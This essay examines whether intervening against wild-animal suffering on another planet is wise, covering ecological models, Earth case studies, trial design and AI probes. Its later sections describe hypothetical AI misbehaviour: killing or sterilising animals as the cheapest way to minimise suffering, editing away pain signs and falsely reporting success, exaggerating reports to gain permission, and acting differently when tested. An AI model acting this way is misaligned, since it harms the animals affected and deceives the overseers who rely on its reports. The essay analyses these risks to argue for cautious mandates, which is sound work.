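Three species are enough to show the difficulty. Foxes eat rabbits and kill stoats, and stoats eat rabbits. If people remove the foxes, rabbits gain because no fox eats them, but lose because there are more stoats. Let *f* be the amount by which one fox slows the growth of the rabbit population, *p* the amount by which one stoat does, and *m* the number of stoats that eventually take the place of each fox. In a simple model, rabbits increase only if

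*f* > *mp*

If a fox eats three rabbits in the time a stoat eats two, removing the foxes increases the number of rabbits when one stoat replaces each fox and decreases it when two do. Someone who knew exactly how many rabbits each predator ate could still wrongly predict whether rabbits would increase or decrease, because the number of stoats that would replace each fox is hard to observe while the foxes are there.

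Real food webs have many more species and therefore many more of these indirect routes. In 1988 the ecologist Peter Yodzis studied how much they matter. He took published food webs, which record what eats what, and gave the links plausible strengths at random because nobody had measured them. He then calculated the long-run effect of steadily adding or removing members of one species. When he drew new random strengths for the same web, the predicted effect on another species often changed from an increase to a decrease.

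Some responses in food-web models come out the same way almost every time, and better measurements make more responses predictable. But visitors to another planet would need years of work just to find out what eats what, and Yodzis's result implies that knowing this wouldn't be enough to predict the effects of intervening.

Attempts to fix one problem can also create another. Johannsen suggests developing plants for predators to eat, so that predators wouldn't starve when prey had fewer young. Delon and Purves point out that well-fed cats still hunt, that the new plants might crowd out native ones, and that predators which ate plants would compete with their former prey for food. The side effects of separate changes might combine. Ten genetic changes have 45 pairs that could interact, and a hundred have 4,950. A second gene drive might overwrite an unwanted edit, but it couldn't undo the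 effects the edit had already had on the rest of the ecosystem.

### Removing predators doesn't remove the surplus

It is easier to predict that removing predators would not reduce deaths among the young for long, because the number that die depends on how many are born and not on what kills them. Suppose a pair of grazers has ten young and loses five to predators, two to hunger and one to disease. Without predators, the herds would grow until hunger and disease killed all eight.

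Removing predators can even increase the number of animals that die without breeding. If each pair has ten young, and the land supports 1,000 breeding pairs with predators and 1,500 without them, that number rises from 8,000 to 12,000 per generation. Underfed females of many species have fewer young, which reduces the increase. But if broods shrank from ten to eight, 1,500 pairs would still lose 9,000.

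Whether the grazers would be better off depends on how they live and how they die. A predator may kill in minutes, while starvation can take weeks. But every grazer might benefit from living without fear of predators. Pearce's plan includes contraception partly to deal with the surplus of grazers, so the danger is that the change in the predators' diet works and the contraception fails.

The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that eliminating wolves from Europe clearly reduced suffering and caused no ecological disaster. Delon and Purves grant that there was no disaster, but reply that nobody knows whether suffering rose or fell. Given the arithmetic, their reply seems right.

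### What happened on Earth

People have often changed wild populations on purpose, though rarely for the animals' sake. Four well-known cases show how much the results can vary.

| Intervention | Purpose | Result | What people counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterile screwworm flies in the United States, from the 1950s | Protect livestock | Officials considered the fly eradicated in 1966; a new outbreak began in 2026 | Infested animals and trapped flies |
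| Baits with rabies vaccine for foxes, first tried in Switzerland in 1978 | Protect people and domestic animals | Fox rabies disappeared from most of western and central Europe | Rabies cases |
| Cane toads in Queensland, 1935 | Kill beetles that damaged sugar cane | The beetles survived, and the toads spread across northern Australia | Toads, crops and native species |
| Removal of cats from Macquarie Island, 1985–2000 | Protect seabirds | Rabbits multiplied and stripped the slopes | Rabbits, birds and plants |

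The screwworm campaign is the most encouraging example for anyone who wants to relieve suffering in a biosphere. According to The Gilmer Mirror's *New World screwworm spreading rapidly across Southwestern states* (2026), the fly's maggots can enter a living animal through a wound as small as a tick bite. Officials breed and release sterile males. A female mates only once, so if her mate is sterile, none of her eggs hatch.

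Suppose there are *N* wild males and *S* sterile ones, and females don't distinguish between them. If the wild population would otherwise multiply by *R* each generation, the next generation will have

*RN* × *N* / (*N* + *S*)

wild males. The population shrinks only if *S* is greater than (*R* − 1)*N*. If it would otherwise grow fivefold, a million wild males call for more than four million sterile ones, and two million call for more than eight million. A constant supply of sterile flies therefore works better and better as the wild population falls, but can quickly become inadequate if that population grows.

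The recent screwworm outbreak shows that a successful eradication can be reversed. *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026) describes how the United States and its partners pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America after the American eradication. In 2023 Panama and Costa Rica identified a renewed outbreak, which spread north. By October 2026, Central America and Mexico had reported more than 209,400 cases in animals. Officials confirmed the outbreak's first American case on June 3, 2026, and The Gilmer Mirror reported 139 cases in three states by mid-November, 53 of them from that month. The United States, Mexico and Panama have been raising sterile flies on a huge scale, as the title of KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight* suggests. But on November 29, *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026) reported that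 the fly was still spreading and that there weren't enough sterile flies.

Wild animals are harder to protect than cattle. In October, officials confirmed New World screwworm in an elk that a hunter had killed in Texas (Barker, 2026, *New World screwworm found in elk killed by Texas hunter*). It was the first wildlife case of the American outbreak, although the elk lived on a game ranch (APHIS, *USDA Confirms First Detection of New World Screwworm in U.S. Wildlife*). Deer may be especially vulnerable because nobody has a proven way to treat them in the wild (Davies, 2026, *Screwworm spread across Texas threatens livestock — and millions of wild deer*).

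Decades without maggots in living flesh are a great benefit, even though the fly has returned. But the benefit lasted only while people kept the fly out. Visitors who used the same method on another planet would have to keep running their factories and monitoring for the parasite as long as it survived anywhere within reach of the herds.

APHIS's *Confirmed Detections of New World Screwworm*, the official count, lists infested animals by place, species, date and status, along with traps that caught wild flies. This is a fair measure of suffering from screwworm, since an infested animal is almost certainly in pain, but it doesn't measure how the animals fared otherwise. Deer herds in Texas grew after the fly disappeared, and it is unknown whether the extra deer mostly ate well or went hungry. Fox numbers rose in much of Europe once rabies was gone, which was presumably worse for the voles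 they eat.

Cane toads did great damage because their poison kills predators that try to eat them, including quolls and large lizards. The lizards had been eating turtle eggs, and after they declined, more eggs survived along some rivers. Conservationists consider the toads a disaster, but no one knows whether they increased suffering, so even this failure doesn't show that interference tends to make animals' lives worse.

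On Macquarie Island, some ecologists blamed the explosion in rabbit numbers on the loss of the cats. Others replied that the main cause was the declining effectiveness of a virus that managers had been using against the rabbits since 1978. They disagreed even with hindsight about a small, treeless island with few mammals and a long history of research. Managers later killed all the rabbits, rats and mice, and declared the island free of them in 2014, so the damage wasn't beyond repair. But visitors to another planet would struggle to correct a mistake if they couldn't agree on what had gone wrong.

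The usual counts did not include the animals' overall welfare in any of the four cases. The two successes targeted one parasite and one disease, while the failures added or removed a predator. Four famous cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is what we would expect from the food-web models, because changing a predator can affect other species in many more ways.

Delon and Purves also cite industrial farming, which has worn out soils and created dead zones in the sea, as evidence that people predict ecological effects badly. The example is weaker than it looks, because farmers were trying to grow more food and often had little reason to look for other effects. A team that cared about the effects on wild animals would at least be looking for them, though it might not find them in time.

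### What is harder on another planet

The people who removed the cats from Macquarie Island were familiar with cats, knew how often rabbits breed, and knew what the island had looked like a century earlier. Visitors to another planet would have no such knowledge of its species or its past.

Without a baseline, they couldn't tell their own effects from ordinary change. If the number of starving calves in a herd typically varies by 50% from season to season, a 20% improvement is easy to miss. By a common statistical rule of thumb, reliably detecting it takes about

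16 × (50/20)² = 100

seasons of data from treated herds and another 100 from untreated ones. Ten herds of each kind could supply this in ten seasons, provided that the herds were independent of one another. If a slow cycle in the planet's climate affected all of them at once, the visitors would have to watch for much longer.

Unknown life cycles could make a harmful treatment look like a success. A drug might clear every worm from the grazers, and the visitors might learn only years later that it had killed the larvae of the animal that pollinates the grazers' food. Johannsen's plan to start with small changes would help only if the visitors knew which other species to monitor.

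Their information would also be out of date. A probe that travels at a tenth of the speed of light takes 10,000 years to reach a planet 1,000 light years away. The light that astronomers saw at launch was already 1,000 years old. The probe therefore arrives

1,000 + 1,000/0.1 = 11,000

years after the state that they observed. At a hundredth of the speed of light, the gap is 101,000 years. Earth's last ice age ended a little over 11,000 years ago. Since then the Sahara has turned from grassland to desert, mammoths have died out, and people have invented farming.

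A probe could observe the planet again when it arrived, so it wouldn't have to rely on outdated information. But preparing it would be difficult, because its designers would have to choose tools for animals that might be extinct by then, or equip it to make whatever it needed. Once there, it would wait 2,000 years for an answer to any question it sent home, so whoever or whatever was on board would have to make the decisions.

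### Does change itself tend to make lives worse?

Gloor reports an argument by Michael St Jules that we should expect changes in conditions to lower animals' average welfare, rather than merely be uncertain about the effect. Animals are adapted to particular conditions, such as a range of temperatures, a certain amount of competition and the local diseases, so a random change is more likely to leave them worse suited to their conditions than better suited. St Jules holds this view only weakly and in the absence of further evidence.

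For example, an animal whose fur suits its climate is worse off if the climate gets warmer or colder. Let *x* be the distance from the ideal temperature, and suppose that welfare falls by *kx*², where *k* measures how sensitive the animal is. If a change is equally likely to go either way, the average temperature stays the same, but average welfare falls by *k* times the average of *x*². Doubling the size of the change quadruples the average loss.

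Food is different because more of it usually helps, whatever the animals are used to. Animals are adapted to parasites only in that they can survive them, and few would be worse off without them. St Jules's argument is therefore strongest against an intervention's accidental side effects and weakest against its intended effect, which is chosen rather than random. For visitors who reduce brood sizes so that calves have more to eat, it is a reason to keep everything else as steady as possible.

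It also depends on welfare rising and falling with an animal's chances of surviving and breeding. That often holds for an animal that is too hot or too cold, but natural selection favors traits that help animals reproduce, whether or not they improve welfare, so some changes could make animals less successful but happier. The loss may also be temporary if later generations adapt, which takes a few years for flies and many centuries for elephants.

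Conditions on a planet also change without outside intervention, as when the climate shifts or new diseases appear. If change tends to lower welfare, many wild animals are already worse off than they would be in a stable world. That would strengthen both the case for helping them and the case for caution about how to do it.

### Research first

Johannsen accepts that people know too little to begin large interventions, but concludes that they have a duty to do the research. A doctor with no treatment for a painful disease has no duty to try random treatments on patients, but a society that could afford to look for a treatment and never did would be neglecting them. By the same reasoning, people who found suffering grazers would have no duty to intervene while they didn't know how, but they would have a duty to try to learn.

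The post *three preconditions for helping wild animals at scale* recommends working backwards from the desired outcome to its preconditions, and then to the activities that would establish them. For the grazers, the desired outcome is better lives, so the research would have to start with a way to measure how a grazer's life is going. Otherwise the visitors would repeat the practice on Earth of counting infested animals and hoping that the animals' lives improve.

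Delon and Purves also want research, but they are less hopeful about it. They recommend what conservationists call adaptive management, in which people try something on a small scale, compare the result with what they predicted, revise the plan and try again. They also suggest adding some measure of well-being to ecological models. They are tempted by the view that the problem is too intractable for more research to achieve much, but they leave the question open.

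Delon and Purves's own discussion of models gives some grounds for hope. Models built on very different assumptions sometimes give the same prediction, which gives ecologists more reason to trust it. One example is the Volterra principle. If a poison kills predators and prey at the same rate, prey become more numerous relative to predators, because the poison both kills predators and reduces their food supply. This follows from how predators generally depend on prey, so it might hold for alien animals too. But such predictions are rough. Delon and Purves cite the biologist Richard Levins, who argued that a model can't be precise, general and realistic at once. A model detailed enough to predict how one valley would respond might therefore fail in another.

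Pearce would object that waiting for better models also has consequences, because the worms will certainly go on eating the herds if the visitors don't intervene. Cowen makes a similar point when he notes that people already interfere with nature all the time without knowing the effects. Delon and Purves reply that this doesn't justify more interference, especially if the new kind makes ecosystems less predictable.

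The visitors have no more reason to think the planet's present state is good for its animals than to think a changed one would be, so they can't assume that doing nothing is safer. But if they wait, they can still intervene later, while a self-spreading genetic change might be permanent. According to Gloor, even people who are convinced that suffering predominates in nature have strong reasons to avoid large interventions, including irreversibility and unpredictable knock-on effects. These concerns are not a reason to avoid small interventions, such as giving a drug to one sick herd.

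### How much a trial is worth

Suppose the visitors give a planned intervention a 60% chance of doing good worth 50 units and a 40% chance of doing harm worth 100. Acting at once has an expected value of

0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10

so leaving the planet alone, which counts as zero, is better. Now suppose that they can run a trial first. It gives the right verdict 90% of the time, whether the intervention is good or bad, and they go ahead only if the verdict is favourable. A good intervention passes with a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and a bad one slips through with a probability of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. The expected value is

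0.54 × 50 − 0.04 × 100 = +23

The visitors should reject the plan without a trial, but the trial makes it worth pursuing. If the result is favourable, the chance that the intervention is good rises from 60% to about 93% (0.54/0.58).

Delay reduces this value only slightly. If the benefits and harms would build up evenly over 1,000 years and the trial takes 100, the delay removes a tenth of both, and the expected value falls from 23 to 20.7. Pearce's worry about inaction therefore supports starting trials soon but gives little reason to skip them. The animals that die during the trial still lose their chance of help, unless the visitors can treat them in some other way.

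The result depends much more on the trial's accuracy. If it is right with probability *a*, the expected value is

0.6*a* × 50 − 0.4(1 − *a*) × 100 = 70*a* − 40

which is positive only when *a* is above 4/7, or about 57%. A perfect trial would be worth 30. A trial that is right 55% of the time is worth nothing, because even after a favourable verdict the visitors should leave the planet alone. So what matters is how well success in the trial predicts success on the whole planet.

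A good trial would also be reversible. Contraceptive vaccines wear off, and sterile flies die within weeks, so people can stop if things go badly. The trial may still harm the animals in it, and the visitors should subtract that harm from its value. If the harm averaged 5 units, the whole plan would be worth 18 instead of 23.

### When no trial can be representative

An island is the obvious place for a trial because the sea limits how far mistakes can spread. But islands usually have fewer species than continents, so a change has fewer indirect ways to cause harm, which limits what the trial can reveal. Delon and Purves give the example of rodents on an isolated mountaintop. An experiment there would carry little ecological risk, but it would fall far short of addressing suffering on a global scale, and if such habitats were connected, the effects would again be hard to predict.

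Some effects appear only at full scale. If the visitors treat one valley and its predators run short of calves, the predators can move to the next valley. Once the visitors have treated every valley, the predators have nowhere left to go, so they starve or switch to other prey. A hundred successful trials in single valleys would not reveal this. The visitors could learn something by treating larger and larger areas, but they could not test the last step, from most of the planet to all of it, beforehand.

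A trial can also easily miss rare events. A drought severe enough to wipe out grazers with small broods might come once every 200 years on average, in which case a 50-year trial would have about a 78% chance of ending before one arrived. Slow effects, such as the evolution of resistance to a contraceptive, are also easy to miss. For an animal that first breeds at age twenty, watching fifty generations would take at least a thousand years.

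A gene drive that can spread through the whole species may be impossible to test without starting the full intervention, since a few edited grazers could carry it over a mountain pass to the rest of the population. The visitors could test a version that dies out after several generations, but its success would be little evidence of what a permanent version would do in its hundredth generation.

The visitors might also have no second population to use as a control. The planet's seas might form a single ocean, with one species of small swimmer that almost everything else depends on for food and that gathers each year in one place to breed. The visitors could study the swimmers in tanks and build models of the ocean, but they couldn't change half the population and compare it with the other half. If these methods didn't bring their accuracy above the threshold, they would have to rely on their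 original estimate, which in the example above was a reason not to act.

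## Should an AI expanding into space be given this task?

The visitors in these examples might be AIs rather than people. In his London lecture, Pearce calls human spacefaring "unrealistic" and argues that only AI could end the suffering on other planets within reach. Distance is a good reason to agree with him, since a crew would have to survive a journey of thousands of years. An AI that made the trip alone would be too far away to ask for instructions, so its makers would have to decide its goals and the limits on its actions in advance.

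### A machine that feels nothing

Pearce raises a difficulty with his own proposal. He thinks digital computers are "zombies", without experiences. When a person sees a red ball roll past, colour, shape and movement come together in one experience. Philosophers call this binding, and Pearce holds that ordinary computers can't support it. A computer without experiences would have no first-hand knowledge of pain, but it would have to tell sentient organisms from insentient ones. Pearce asks how it could do this and what the physical signature of suffering is, and leaves both questions open.

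A machine could detect suffering without being able to suffer itself. A colour-blind chemist can sort red dyes from green ones with an instrument that measures wavelengths, because people who see colours have already worked out which wavelengths look red. Scientists on Earth could calibrate a detector of suffering in the same way, against people who report how they feel. But alien grazers can't report how they feel, so the machine would have to apply a rule worked out on human brains to a very different kind of tissue. A human crew would face much the same problem, so it is a weak reason to send people instead and a better reason to learn more about suffering before launching anything.

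If Pearce is wrong and the machines can feel, people would also have to consider the welfare of perhaps millions of them on journeys lasting thousands of years.

### Whose wishes should it follow?

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that a superintelligence should do what humans would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. It would act on those wishes where they agree.

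Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, objects that under this plan animals would count only as much as humans turned out to care about them. Moret compares the plan to an AI that follows only the extrapolated wishes of men, or of the chief executive whose laboratory built it. Such an AI might treat everyone else well, but nobody would want to rely on that. Moret therefore proposes a sentientist version, in which the AI pursues what all sentient beings it can affect would agree they want. It would build a detailed model of each mind, improve the model without changing the animal, and act on the wishes that the improved models share. It would include any being with a non-negligible chance of sentience.

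Moret mentions animals on other planets mainly as possible victims of human seeding, but the definition would cover native animals as soon as the AI could affect them. The AI would then have to work out what a grazer would want if she knew more and thought faster. Moret admits that nobody knows what a squirrel's extrapolated wishes would be, but argues that this is no reason to leave squirrels out. That seems fair for simple wishes, such as to be free of pain. But an AI that can model a grazer's mind in detail must already have solved the problem that Pearce leaves open.

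Under Moret's proposal, future beings count only once they exist. Otherwise the AI could create huge numbers of digital minds with easily satisfied wishes and let those wishes outweigh everyone else's. But the rule has an awkward result on the grazers' planet, where only humans or other outsiders could object to letting the herds die out if the living grazers didn't mind having no young.

### Ants, worms and other small animals

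In *Moral Value for Sentient Animals*, Dearnaley (2023) argues that an AI that gave every sentient animal equal weight would endanger humans. Earth has about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for each person, so human welfare would barely affect the AI's calculations. A person also needs about ten million times as many resources as an ant. The AI could therefore raise total welfare by phasing out humans to make room for more ants, and later by replacing the ants with something even smaller. Dearnaley thinks that if the AI's designers forbade extinction, it could comply by keeping about a hundred people.

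Giving more weight to bigger brains helps surprisingly little. Suppose an animal's weight is the logarithm of its number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A human with 10¹⁴ synapses gets 14 units and an ant with 10⁸ gets 8, so ants would still outweigh humans by

2,500,000 × 8/14 ≈ 1.4 million to one

Dearnaley finds that the AI would have a reason to replace one species with another unless each animal's moral weight were proportional to the resources it needs. He admits that this weighting is a fudge with no moral justification of its own.

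By the same arithmetic, if a grazer carried 10,000 sentient worms and every animal had an equal vote, the worms would outvote her about what happens in her own body. This is a serious objection to any AI that adds up equal votes and maximises the total. It is weaker against an AI that must respect certain claims of each individual regardless of numbers, or that weighs animals by how intensely they feel. Moret's AI looks for agreement, so it need not simply count votes, but its designers would still have to decide what it should do when a worm and a grazer want incompatible things.

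The problem also arises outside AI design. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three recent books on the moral standing of animals and machines, finds that all three contain principles that look radical if taken at face value.

### Why killing is the cheapest way to minimise suffering

Designers might prefer a simpler instruction, such as to minimise suffering, but an AI could then choose, without malice or miscalculation, to kill every animal on a planet. Suppose the planet has 10 trillion sentient animals, which together experience about 19 million years of suffering every year by O'Brien's measure. Killing them all, with one minute of suffering each, would add about 19 million years once, and there would be no suffering afterwards. A redesign that steadily reduced the suffering to zero over 1,000 years would allow about 9.5 billion years of it, 500 times as much. Killing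 would also take less equipment and far less knowledge of the animals.

An AI forbidden to kill would look for the next easiest way to relieve the suffering. The table adds one rule at a time.

| Rule added | A cheap method that remains |
|---|---|
| None | Kill every animal quickly |
| Kill no sentient animal | Sterilise them all and wait |
| Let no species die out | Keep about a hundred of each species |
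| Keep every population at its present size | Sedate the animals for life and feed them by machine |
| Keep the animals awake and active | Remove the behaviour that the AI counts as a sign of suffering |

The last method is especially worrying on another planet, because the AI would depend on outward signs of pain. If it recognised pain by limping and wound care, it could edit the grazers so that they no longer limped or tended wounds, then report success even though they were in as much pain as before.

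A ban on killing can also forbid too much. If the worms are sentient, it rules out killing them with the drug that would cure the grazers. The designers would have to decide whether an AI that protects the grazers has killed the predators that starve as a result. In a comment on Anima International's *What would an animal aligned AI be aligned to*, a reader asks whether managers should be limited to methods that sterilise rather than kill. That would spare the living animals, but it would still allow the AI to end the biosphere, which many people reject for reasons unrelated to killing.

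A narrower task gives the AI less to gain from drastic methods. Even so, the easiest way for an AI to rid the grazers of worms is to eliminate the grazers. The instruction would have to specify everything the AI must not change, and nobody could write a complete list for a planet they had never seen.

### Would AI that is good for humans be good for animals?

From March 23 to 29, 2026, members of the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, debated whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at virtually all cognitive tasks, would go well for animals if it went well for humans. The forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026) charts the final vote. In the discussion thread, Tremlett's *AGI & Animals* (2026), participant Steven Rouk said the chart showed a slight majority for "disagree", with clusters of votes around "mostly disagree"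 and "slightly agree" and a large gap around "mostly agree".

Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at Wild Animal Initiative, puts the chance of things going well for animals at about 30%. By this he means that their good experiences outweigh their bad ones, and that the ratio is meaningfully better than today. He expects that an AI that serves humans well will probably have values close to those of an average person now, and people with such values allow factory farming and mostly ignore suffering in the wild. He sees little hope of improvement if those values become fixed.

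Dickens (2026), in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good*, arrives at 70%. He gives a 30% chance to futures in which people have time to solve the problem of AI's values properly, and thinks such a solution would be good for animals 80% of the time. He gives a 15% chance to futures in which something like today's techniques turns out to be enough, and thinks these would be good for animals half the time. Given that one of these happens, the chance of a good result for animals is

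(0.30 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.50) / (0.30 + 0.15) = 0.70

Most of the optimism comes from the proper solution. If people are expected to rely on today's techniques, only Dickens's 50% figure applies, and it is much closer to Eckerström Liedholm's estimate. Dickens describes the essay as speculation.

Jim Buhler voted 0%, but he explained in Tremlett's thread that he rejects both the belief that AGI would go well for animals and the belief that it would go badly. He argues that there are important considerations on both sides and that people have surely missed some of them, and he sees little reason to think that anyone's way of weighing them beats chance. His position is a useful warning against treating either 30% or 70% as a measurement. It doesn't settle what to do with a probe, because the probe's makers have to give it some instructions even if they are agnostic.

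### Planets that somebody wants to use

Dickens also argues for optimism, though he isn't confident that the argument is decisive. In *The resource constraints argument*, he reasons that even an AI that cared only about humans would probably not fill the universe with wild animals. Matter and energy used for forests could not be used for things people want more, and people on Earth have kept giving up untouched land for other uses. He adds that nature produces suffering only incidentally, while the AI would be deliberately producing human flourishing, so the good should outweigh the bad. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you’re AI-pilled?* is less hopeful. It suggests that people may want nature reserves throughout the universe, and may copy nature exactly, including the suffering, because that is the obvious default.

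This argument is about whether people would create more nature. If a planet already has animals, the same competition for resources gives an AI a reason to clear it. In *Welfare Biology and AI*, Drescher (2026) considers a superintelligence that destroys Earth's biosphere by harvesting the Sun. An AI might do the same around the grazers' star without considering whether their lives were good or bad.

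How the animals died would then be a side effect of the engineering. If the AI blocked the starlight, the plants would die and the animals would starve. Two weeks of starvation is 20,160 minutes, so if each of the 10 trillion animals suffered that long, the total would equal about 20,000 ordinary years of the planet's suffering by O'Brien's measure. A strict negative utilitarian might still welcome the result, since no suffering would follow. But nobody should count it as a rescue, and an AI with the same equipment could at least have made the deaths painless.

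An AI would give up very little by sparing such planets, since even if animals are common, only about one star in 33,000 may have a planet with them. Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a small sacrifice can still be refused. He compares the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth to roughly $77 out of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, and notes that Arnault doesn't give $77 to whoever asks. Dickens, replying to a reader of his own essay, wrote that an ethical AI should give up such a small share of the universe because it might be wrong about what matters.

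These two views are compatible. An AI that gives alien life no weight would take the planet, while one that gives it even slight weight could leave it alone with little loss. But that second AI might also keep the grazers as scenery or a scientific curiosity and leave their worms untreated indefinitely. Treatment would use resources too, so an AI that served only human wishes would provide it only if people wanted it.

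### Trust in the agent

Even with a perfect model of the planet's ecology, which nobody is likely to have, the AI's makers couldn't predict what it would do without also knowing how it weighs animals against everything else.

There is little evidence from current systems. Eckerström Liedholm cites research in which AI systems inherited cultural biases against certain animals, and a review of about 70 AI guidelines and policy documents, only two of which explicitly mentioned animal welfare. Anthropic has since included the welfare of animals and all sentient beings in the constitution for its Claude models, a document that describes how it wants them to behave. Participants in the debate noted that Claude's scores on AnimalHarmBench, a test of regard for animals, rose significantly between versions 4.5 and 4.6, and some attributed the rise to the new line. They may be right, but new versions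 differ in many ways, so the rise could have other causes.

A good score on questions about animals may also be a poor guide to what a model does when nobody mentions animals. The EA Forum lists a test of AI agents, *Your AI Travel agent would book you a bullfight*, which Jasmine Brazilek published on March 31, 2026. An AI running a mine on another planet would be in a similar position if its instructions covered only metal.

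Tests are also limited because a small change in the format of a question can reverse a model's answer, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. If an AI passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the usual 95% standard. Across 3 million planets, that rate would mean about 9,000 failures, even if the planets resembled the tests. If the probes carried copies of one AI, they would share its flaws, so a mistake on one planet might recur on every planet like it.

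An AI's values can also be fixed too early. Anima International warns in an essay that shaping what AIs learn before people hand over control could be the last chance to influence how future animals fare. A probe launched in 2003 and programmed to reflect Nussbaum's doubts at the time about whether molluscs are sentient might still be ignoring octopus-like animals 10,000 years later.

Dickens argues that a safe superintelligence must either have fixed values or be corrigible, meaning that it obeys its masters and lets them change its goals. In *Which types of AI alignment research*, he places AI training methods on a spectrum from doing what users want at the moment to respecting the preferences of all beings, and expects the second to be better for animals. But he warns that an AI acting boldly on its own view of ethics could be catastrophic if its goal were even slightly wrong.

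Corrigibility is therefore attractive for a probe, but it works badly at a distance. If a probe 1,000 light years away released a harmful gene drive, an order to stop it would arrive at least 2,000 years later, and an efficient drive could spread through the herds in 200 years. An obedient probe would also obey whoever controlled the transmitter by then.

### Three mandates

An AI's makers could limit the damage from its mistakes by restricting what it may do. The table compares three mandates for a probe 1,000 light years from home.

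| Mandate | What its makers have to trust | What the animals get | Chance to correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | That it will keep out and take nothing | No relief | Good, if it still accepts new orders |
| Study and report | Its observations and its honesty | No relief for at least 2,000 years | Good |
| Intervene at discretion | Its detection of suffering, its forecasts and its values | Relief or disaster, perhaps within decades | Almost none |

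A ban on intervention is the easiest rule to state, but it has to cover more than treating animals, because an AI that never touched one could still carry microbes to the planet or dim its star. The ban also requires the probe to let animals drown even when it has the equipment to save them. The ban's main advantage is that people can relax it later, unless they have made it permanent.

Studying the planet and reporting back would give people the knowledge they need to relax the restriction. By O'Brien's measure, the planet would have about 38 billion years of suffering while the report and the reply were in transit. That is a terrible amount, but the value of keeping options open probably outweighs it when a mistake would be permanent. The AI's makers could reduce the suffering by approving a few small acts in advance, such as pulling an animal out of the water or giving one sick herd a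 drug that wears off.

The weak point is the report, because people at home couldn't check it. An AI that wanted permission to act might exaggerate the suffering, and one with no interest in animals might overlook it. A second probe with an AI of a different design would help, although two systems trained on human writing could share blind spots.

Giving the AI discretion offers the fastest relief, but the AI must correctly judge which animals suffer, correctly predict what its intervention will do, and have acceptable values. Suppose each of these has a 90% chance of holding, although nobody yet has grounds for figures that high. If they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.9³, or about 73%. That would be enough if a failure did twice as much harm as a success did good, which requires a 67% chance of success, but not if it did three times as much, which requires 75%.

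For planets in our own galaxy, studying and reporting is therefore the best of the three options. Even from a planet 50,000 light years away, a report and its reply would take 100,000 years, which is a ten-thousandth of a billion-year future. From a galaxy a billion light years away, they would take more than two billion years, and the animals in the report would probably be extinct before any reply arrived. The makers of a probe sent that far would have to choose before launch between forbidding it to intervene and trusting its judgement completely.
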